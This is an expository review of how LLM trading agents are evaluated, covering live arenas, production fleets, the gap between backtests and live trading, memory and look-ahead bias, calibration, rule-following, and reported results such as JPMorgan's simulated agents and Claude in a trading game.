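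For Season 1.5, Nof1 ran eight models in four competitions, giving 32 accounts of $10,000 each. One competition was a baseline. The others imposed strict stop-losses, showed the models their rivals' rankings, or allowed maximum leverage. Sina reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made money and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 won, returning 12.1% across all four competitions and 34.6% in the one that showed rankings. If the four accounts count equally, it averaged 4.6% in the other three.

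Season 2 had not begun by 27 November 2026. Nof1 plans longer tests and comparisons with simple rules such as buying and holding. Sina also cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracks 11 such arenas and found that the median model made money in only two of them.

### Two fleets in production

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* follows many more agents for longer. Its record spans about six months, but its two fleets of agents traded for 21 and 69 days, with almost three months between them.

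In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model, traded real ether for memecoins (tokens based on internet jokes) in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% ended with a profit, and the median account kept about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a token cost about 4.6%. The platform also periodically eliminated the weakest token, so these losses are weak evidence of how the agents would do in an ordinary market.

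The second fleet had 500 to 599 agents trading perpetual futures from June to August, mostly with simulated money. By late July they had lost $217,000 with a fee of 5.5 basis points per trade, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Simulated orders filled at the current price, whereas real orders often fill at a different price, so the real losses would probably have been larger. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

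The record is most useful for explaining how the agents behaved. Their median leverage was 5 in both calm and turbulent markets. The exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest conditions and 4.3% in the most turbulent. An automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average position by 39 basis points, but none of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the agents profitable overall.

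The harness also influenced what the agents bought. It listed the three coins that had risen most, and agents picked the third coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The same model could therefore trade differently in two arenas that show lists of different lengths.

### Do the rankings agree?

Four models traded in both LiveTradeBench and the first season of Alpha Arena:

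| Model | US stocks | Polymarket | Alpha Arena, Season 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5.3% | −24.0% | −62.7% |
| Grok 4 | +4.3% | +7.4% | −45.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.5% | −4.7% | +4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0% | −35.2% | −56.7% |

Of the four models, GPT-5 ranked first in stocks and last in Alpha Arena. Across all 21 models in LiveTradeBench, the rank correlation between stock returns and Polymarket returns was only 0.17. Scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had almost no correlation with stock returns.

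Qwen is a brand name for many models, and their trading results are mixed. Different Qwen models won the first season of Alpha Arena, had the highest return in KTD-Fin's backtest, and earned the most, 9.9%, in a live currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). Another Qwen model came last in both LiveTradeBench markets, and both of the losing production fleets used Qwen models.

Arenas differ in their assets, dates and harnesses, so comparing them can't show why rankings change. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, provide a better comparison. They backtested 32 trading methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2025, fixed the settings, and then ran 14 of the methods with simulated money on the exchange OKX from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Eight of the 14 were conventional machine-learning models, and five of the other six used language models. All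 eight machine-learning models made money in the 2025 backtest, but only two did in the 2026 run. The other six methods all lost money in the backtest and made money in 2026.

They also backtested the 14 methods on the same days of 2026 as the simulated live trading. The ranking by return in simulated live trading has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking in this backtest, but −0.48 with the ranking in the 2025 backtest. The change in the market therefore explains the reversal far better than any difference between a backtest and an exchange.

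Individual returns still differed. Qwen earned 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% in simulated trading over the same days. Slow or badly priced orders don't explain the size of such gaps across the 14 methods. Random variation in the model's answers may explain part of Qwen's gap.

Finally, Yu, Zhou and colleagues gave four methods real money from 24 August to 21 September. All three tests charged the exchange's fees.

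| Method | Backtest | Simulated money | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +6.18% | +10.10% | +3.72% |
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | +0.34% | −0.79% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| Holding bitcoin | +11.63% | +11.63% | +11.63% |

The ranking of the four methods hardly changed, and all of them trailed bitcoin. The average gap between the intended price and the price paid was about six times as large with real money as with simulated money. Real orders therefore affect the size of a return, but a test of four methods over four weeks is too small to show how much they usually cost.

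Small trading costs can also change how models rank when their returns are close. In LiveOption's test of options that expire the same day, three models had slightly positive average returns until Luo and colleagues charged a realistic spread. All three then lost money, and the ranking changed.

### How a live test can still mislead

The winner can depend on the day someone checks the results. Partway through Alpha Arena's first season, Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reported DeepSeek in the lead with a gain of 46%, but DeepSeek finished with a gain of 4.9%. An agent without skill will be ahead of its comparator on many days, so an organiser who can choose the closing date can often choose the winner. Statistical tests have the same problem. The production-record researchers repeatedly checked one result as data arrived, and its p-value (the probability of a result at least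 that strong by chance) went from 0.0067, low enough to report as a discovery, to 0.19 and then to 0.0277.

Adding and removing entrants can also distort a leaderboard. If a company enters ten agents and later withdraws the six that are losing, the leaderboard has the same survivorship bias as a stock list that omits bankrupt companies. An agent that joins late may miss a crash or a rally that the others traded through. Whole arenas can disappear too, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that many run only briefly because their agents mostly lose money.

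Revising a prompt midway creates a new agent, so its returns should start from zero while the old version's losses stay in the table. Nof1 found that even small wording changes altered how the models traded. Some models misread a price list that ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt explained the order. Rule changes also affect returns. In the second production fleet, the fee went from 4.5 to 14.5 and then to 5.5 basis points, so the researchers recalculated all returns at one rate before comparing periods.

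Even with fixed rules, an agent's returns can depend on luck in when it starts. In the production record, two identical agents that started 15 minutes apart ended with a loss of $88 and a gain of $21. Another such pair ended with a gain of $9 and a loss of $75. Live records can also contain timing errors that mislead later analysis. The same team once thought it had found a profitable delay between two markets, but withdrew the claim after finding that the delay came from bad timestamps.

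### Backtests first, then a registered live test

Backtests can show what an agent does and why, because a researcher can repeat the same days, change one thing at a time and include past crashes. They should lead to a prediction precise enough for a live test to prove wrong. For example, the agents in rta-bench-1 sold most of their stocks during the 2020 crash and bought back late. A researcher could predict that if the index falls 10% from its peak, the agent will cut its share in stocks by at least half within 20 trading days. The plan should state that the prediction remains untested if no such fall occurs during the live test.

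Registration in advance means publishing the plan, with a date nobody can alter, before the first trade. The plan from "Setting the rules of the test" needs a few additions for live trading:

- the exact model version and a hash of the prompt;
- a fixed closing date, with no early announcement of a winner;
- the number of identical copies that will trade in parallel;
- the result that would count as a failure;
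- what happens if the exchange goes down or the developer withdraws the model;
- a promise to report every entrant, including those that stop early.

Registering an analysis before the trades are made prevents researchers from changing it later and from choosing a question because they have seen the answer. The production team registered one analysis on 25 July 2026, for positions that had closed by 24 July. The outcomes already existed, so this registration prevented only later changes to the analysis.

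The strategies an agent is compared with should trade live alongside it and pay the same fees. It also helps to simulate random players, to measure how much a player without skill could earn by luck. *Can AI beat the market?*, a notice for a 122-day public contest, describes how the contest's organisers first simulated 20,000 such players per asset, with fees.

After the live test, the researcher can replay the same days in the backtest harness. If the model hasn't changed, its training data can't include those days. Replaying them 20 times shows whether the live run was typical for the agent. Comparing the recorded live orders with their simulated fills shows how far the harness underestimated costs.

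A short live test can measure an agent's behaviour and costs much sooner than its skill. How often the agent trades, or how much cash it holds, may be clear within weeks. But a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over 122 days has a standard error of about 1.7, so only a ratio above roughly 3.5 would be significant, and the test can't confirm a modest advantage. It can still cast serious doubt on an extreme one. If an agent had a Sharpe ratio of 5 in its backtest and one near zero over 122 live days, luck would be unlikely to explain the whole drop.

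## Deciding whether a return is evidence of useful judgement

Researchers disagree about whether a return shows good judgement, even when the agent's data had correct timestamps, the harness charged realistic costs, and the return beat a fair comparator.

### The case against reported alpha

Ye and colleagues argue in *The Alpha Illusion* that the alpha reported for trading agents is not evidence that anyone should deploy them. Their conclusion, quoted by harbourfrontquant, is that public results can't yet separate predictive ability from the effects of memory, missing costs and short samples. When they reproduced TradingAgents, including costs alone halved the Sharpe ratio.

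They also name three problems that would remain in a clean test. A trader can't rely on a model's stated confidence as a probability. A model can explain a trade well and still execute it badly. And its general beliefs about companies can create a hidden exposure, for example to famous technology firms if it tends to favor them.

Ye and colleagues propose six reporting rules so that readers can tell whether a paper offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a system ready for deployment, or proof that an agent can trade on its own. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. They also propose limiting the language model to extracting information from news and company filings, while separate programs make the forecasts, control risk, set position sizes and place the orders.

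Their argument is about the evidence, so it doesn't show that agents lack ability. Better tests could answer it, and two lines of research have made some progress towards such tests.

### Headlines from after the cutoff

Lopez-Lira and Tang, in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had the model judge whether headlines from after its training cutoff were good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. The model's scores still predicted returns, more strongly for small companies. Gao and colleagues' ratings also predicted returns in 2024, after their model's cutoff.

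This is good evidence that a language model can read a headline correctly, but whether the reading earns money depends on how quickly the price moves. Wang scored news using a list of financial words instead of a language model, and found no such predictability among the large companies in rta-bench-1. The score's rank correlation with the stock's return relative to SPY over the next five days was only 0.004. In the intraday prices of 2026, Wang could not measure any remaining move an hour after a headline came out.

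Small companies' prices react more slowly, which could explain the difference, but higher trading costs can cancel the gain. Suppose a small company's shares rise a further 0.3% on average after a good headline, and buying and selling them costs 0.5%. An agent that reads the news correctly will still lose an average of 0.2% per trade. *Agentic Trading* (2026) therefore recommends separate checks for whether a signal is statistically significant and whether anyone could trade on it.

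### A live test of stock recommendations

*Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?* (Fatouros and Metaxas, 2026) tested a complete system, MarketSenseAI. Four agents study a company's news, accounts and share price, and the wider economy. A fifth agent combines their reports and rates the stock on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The system produced its ratings live on the first Friday of each month.

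Fatouros and Metaxas put equal amounts into all the "strong buy" stocks each month. They compared this portfolio with 10,000 random ones that held the same number of stocks from the same list on the same dates.

| | S&P 500 companies | S&P 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies rated | 467 | 94 |
| Months | 19 | 35 |
| Average number of strong buys | 35 | 10 |
| Monthly return of the strong buys | 2.18% | 2.02% |
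| Monthly return of all rated companies | 1.15% | 1.47% |
| Random portfolios that did at least as well | 0.3% | 16.6% |

The returns leave out trading costs, but Fatouros and Metaxas estimate those costs at well under 0.3% a month, too little to remove the first group's advantage of 1.02 points.

The figure of 0.3% makes the result look more certain than it is. A random portfolio of 35 stocks spreads across all industries, while the system's picks clustered in some of them. Financial companies, for example, made up 21.8% of the strong buys but 15.1% of the list. Stocks in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so a clustered portfolio has more very good and very bad months than a random one. The published monthly results show this pattern, with the strong buys ranking among the best or worst 5% of random portfolios in 11 of the 19 months. Random picks would do so in about two.

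A simpler test uses the 19 monthly differences between the strong buys and the whole list. They average 1.02 points with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the standard error is 3.4 / √19, or about 0.8. The average is 1.3 standard errors above zero, which could easily be luck. January 2026 accounts for almost half of the total advantage. If later months had the same average and variation, reaching two standard errors would take about 45 months in total, including these 19.

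Fatouros and Metaxas get a similar result when they subtract the market's return, with a remaining alpha of 1.18% a month and a p-value of 0.17. They conclude that such systems can find alpha that classical factor models don't capture. But they subtracted only the market's return, so momentum or a bet on certain industries could explain the alpha.

The negative ratings also count against the system. Stocks rated "strong sell" gained 2.98% on average over the following month, while those rated "strong buy" gained 1.47% when each rating counts equally. Fatouros and Metaxas suggest that risky stocks did well in a rising market, or that investors who had bet against these companies had to buy the shares back. There were only 180 such ratings, so the result could also be due to chance.

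MarketSenseAI's test is still better evidence than most backtests because it ran live and its comparator controls for the list of stocks and the dates. This evidence justifies continuing the test, preferably with a plan registered in advance and someone other than the system's developers in charge.

### What a high or low return tells us

A return is evidence of judgement only if an agent with judgement is more likely to earn it than an agent without. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a real edge of 3% a year and the other 900 have none. Each agent trades for one year in a test like rta-bench-1, where the standard error of alpha is about 7.2%. An agent passes if its alpha is at least 14.4%, which is two standard errors above zero.

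| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents with an edge of 3% | 6 | 94 |
| 900 agents without an edge | 20 | 880 |

Only about a fifth of the agents that pass have the edge. Failing is even less informative, since nearly 10% of the agents that fail have it, almost the same share as before the test. The result would be much more informative if the edge were 20% a year, because about 78 of the 100 skilled agents would pass and they would make up four fifths of the agents that passed.

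An agent can also judge news correctly and earn nothing because the price already reflects it. A researcher can detect this by scoring each decision twice. The first score uses the move from the last price before the headline, and shows whether the agent understood the news. The second uses the move from the first price at which the agent could buy, and shows whether it could have profited from that understanding. An agent that does well on the first score and badly on the second may be useful for sorting news but should not trade on it.

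A model may know about finance and still fail to apply that knowledge when it builds a portfolio. In *PortBench*, the models scored highly on questions about portfolio management, but their own portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than equal weighting in only 65 of 120 comparisons. Their portfolios held many assets but put too much weight on ones that moved together, so they were poorly diversified.

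### Does the agent know when it is right?

Calibration is one part of judgement that is easier to measure than alpha. An agent is well calibrated if events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In KTD-Fin, the agent already has to attach a confidence to every order. To score these confidences, the researcher has to define in advance the event each one refers to, such as the stock beating the index over the next five days.

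Suppose an agent buys 200 stocks, each time about 70% confident that the stock will beat the index, and 104 of them, or 52%, do. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The gap of 18 points is more than five standard errors, so the agent is clearly overconfident. The real standard error is larger because the same market news affects all purchases made on the same day, but a researcher can still detect overconfidence much sooner than an alpha of 3%.

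As well as being calibrated, an agent should do better on its more confident choices than on its less confident ones. An agent that gives every stock a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help anyone choose between stocks.

The way researchers measure confidence matters. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) used the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers when it classifies news. Their measure uses entropy, which is low when one answer dominates:

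entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

If the model gives "good", "neutral" and "bad" probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39. With 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Lower entropy means higher confidence, and the more confident predictions were more accurate. A portfolio using only these predictions had a Sharpe ratio about 20% higher than one using all predictions, while low-confidence predictions earned no excess return. Asking the model to state its confidence gave no comparable improvement. This supports Ye and colleagues' warning about stated confidence, but it also shows that the entropy of a model's answer probabilities can be a more useful measure of its uncertainty.

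A model can estimate probabilities well and still make a bad decision. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing pictures unrelated to the payoffs. Positive pictures made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but the models' estimates of the chance that the asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. Researchers therefore have to test an agent's orders as well as its forecasts.

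### Does the agent follow its strategy and its rules?

An agent may say that it buys cheap, steady companies and then buy whatever rose most last month. If those purchases do well, a good return can hide the mismatch. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) present a benchmark designed to address such problems. It deducts costs, limits the agent to data available at the time, and evaluates whether the agent's behavior is consistent with a strategy. Qu and Chen want to diagnose how an agent works rather than rank agents by return, because returns in any single period depend largely on the market's path.

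Researchers can use any harness for a simple test of whether an agent follows its strategy and acts on its stated reasons. To test the first, they turn the strategy into conditions a program can check, such as "buy only stocks in the cheaper half of the list", and count how many orders meet them. To test the second, they change one fact in a recorded prompt and run it again. If an agent says it bought a stock because it was cheap, raising the price relative to earnings should make the agent less willing to buy it. If the order stays the same, the stated reason probably had little to do with the decision.

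The stated reasons can also contain ordinary mistakes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three kinds of prompt in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator. They found financial misconceptions, errors carried over from earlier steps, and outdated or invented information in the recommendations. They also report that the models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them. Those returns measure the combined judgement of the model and the supervisor, so a fair comparison would be with the same supervisor working without the model.

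Whether an agent follows rules is the easiest thing to check. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The rule lowered the share of the agent's portfolio held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. The share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs. No alpha in the study was statistically significant, so Wang recommends using agents to carry out rules and getting the trading edge from another source.

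The rule clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but the fall of 30.3 points doesn't measure how often the agent followed it. An agent that already held 40% in cash would have complied without selling anything. A better measure is the share of decisions in uncertain markets after which the agent held at least the required cash. Researchers should calculate it separately for the beginning and end of a long run, in case the agent gradually stops following its instructions.

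An ordinary program can also keep 30% in cash, and it applies the rule every time. Paying for a language model makes sense only for rules that require reading or interpretation, such as selling a stock when the company's auditor resigns over a dispute. An agent that follows such rules reliably could be useful even with an alpha of zero, as long as its owner doesn't expect it to beat the market.

### What published studies report

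Most papers on trading agents leave out much of the information needed to judge their returns. Xu and colleagues assessed 18 studies on six questions each, making 108 judgements. In 20 cases the question didn't apply, because the paper described a design or a simulated market instead of a trading test. The table shows how complete the documentation was in the other 88.

| Question | Studies | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
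|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the information available at the time? | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Could the model remember the period? | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How did the researchers choose the assets? | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| What did trading cost? | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How did they select the agent and repeat the runs? | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Are there separate results for different markets? | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

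Only 6 of the 88 applicable judgements were fully satisfactory, and all six concern the last question. That number may be too high, because the review's text mentions only four such studies.

Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by hand to cover different designs, so the counts don't estimate how common these gaps are in the whole field. The counts also measure what each paper documents, and a researcher can fully document a bad test. The results mean that readers usually can't tell whether a reported return came from skill, not that every return was false.

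*Position*, a larger review by Kong and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports this. It examined 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, looking for discussion of five known biases, including look-ahead, survivorship and cost bias. At most 28% of the papers discussed any one bias. Some papers probably concern tasks where a particular bias hardly matters, and some researchers may have controlled for a bias without discussing it. But every trading backtest has to deal with look-ahead and costs.

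### JPMorgan's eight agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists reported that eight AI agents had beaten a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds in historical simulations. According to eMarketer's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to classify the state of the economy, for example as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), and then divided the money among assets. Cezara (2026), in *AI Portfolio Management Agents Beat the 60/40 Portfolio*, puts their advantage at 0.7 percentage points a year over two decades, with lower volatility. All eight also beat the bank's own model, which classifies the economy by fixed rules.

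The comparison with the fixed rules shows that the language models added something to the simulated result. This may have been better judgement, or memory of events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The bank's rules had no such memory, though the strategists who wrote them could have known about the crisis.

Memory is a serious concern here because the task resembles the one in Jia's tests, where many recent models turned more bearish on crisis months if the prompt included the date. Very little memory would be enough to produce an advantage of 0.7 points a year, which compounds to about 15% over 20 years. An agent would have gained that much by avoiding a single loss of 13% and otherwise matching the 60/40 portfolio. In 2008, a typical 60/40 portfolio of US stocks and bonds lost about a fifth of its value.

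Luck could also explain a margin of this size. Over 20 years, 0.7 points a year is statistically significant only if the yearly difference between the agent and the 60/40 portfolio has a standard deviation below about 1.6 points. The standard deviation would normally be higher for an agent that moves money between assets as the economy changes. The eight winners are weaker evidence than they seem, since all eight traded through the same history with models from just two companies.

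| Question | What the coverage reports | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the models remember the period? | Two decades of simulated trading | Model versions, runs with the dates hidden, and results from after each cutoff |
| Did the agents simply hold a safer mix? | Lower volatility than the 60/40 portfolio | A fixed portfolio with each agent's average weights |
| Could the advantage be luck? | Eight agents ahead of both comparators | Daily returns of every version the bank tried |
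| Would the advantage survive costs? | A margin of 0.7 points a year | Each agent's turnover and the costs charged |

Trading costs matter because the margin is small. If the 0.7 points exclude them and a round trip costs 20 basis points, replacing the portfolio three and a half times a year would use up the advantage.

The published figures therefore support only a claim about a historical simulation. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports a warning from JPMorgan's strategists that the results don't prove AI can consistently beat the market. They wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". A useful next step would be to freeze the eight agents, record how they classify the economy each month, and compare both the classifications and the returns with those of the bank's rules.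 The researchers could check the classifications before the returns become informative.

### Claude against human players

Hong reported in August 2026 that Claude had beaten human traders 76% of the time in one test. The test was a game, which *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026) describes in detail. Players start with $1 million in play money and bet on US stocks and government bonds after seeing the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day before its publication, with market moves blacked out. The game covers 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022.

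Most of the human opponents were website visitors, not professional traders. About half of them lost money, so a player who never placed a bet would have beaten roughly half of them. Six professional traders had played an earlier version and finished with an average of $2.3 million, compared with $2.6 million for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude's profit came from very few days. All ten of its rounds used the same 15 days. On the third day, it bet on average 19 times its wealth against stocks, which fell 3.5%, and 14 times its wealth on bonds, which rose 2.7%. Those bets doubled the account. Recalculating the game from the published average bets gives a final balance of $2.6 million, but leaving out the third and the last day gives less than $0.9 million. Claude predicted the direction correctly in 61% of its bets, or about 18 of 30. A player tossing a coin would do at least that well about 18%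 of the time.

The model may also have recognised the days, all of which came before its training cutoff. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the written reasoning of every model except Grok. The tests of simulated ignorance showed that neither measure reliably prevents a model from using what it remembers.

The evidence about risk is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions were right. The models were prompted to act as a wealthy, middle-aged investor whose entire savings were at stake, but Claude bet an average of 10.8 times its wealth on stocks. At that level, a move of about 9% against it could have wiped out the account. All four models could explain how to size a bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply the idea to markets.

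Bell and colleagues then told stronger versions of the models to use the advice in a book on position sizing that two of the researchers had written. Claude Opus 4.7 cut its average stock bet from 5.2 to 1.7 times its wealth, while its share of correct predictions hardly changed, going from 68% to 65%. Bell and colleagues could test whether the predictions themselves show judgement by running the same game over several hundred days instead of 15, with front pages published after the models' release and a fixed limit on bet size.
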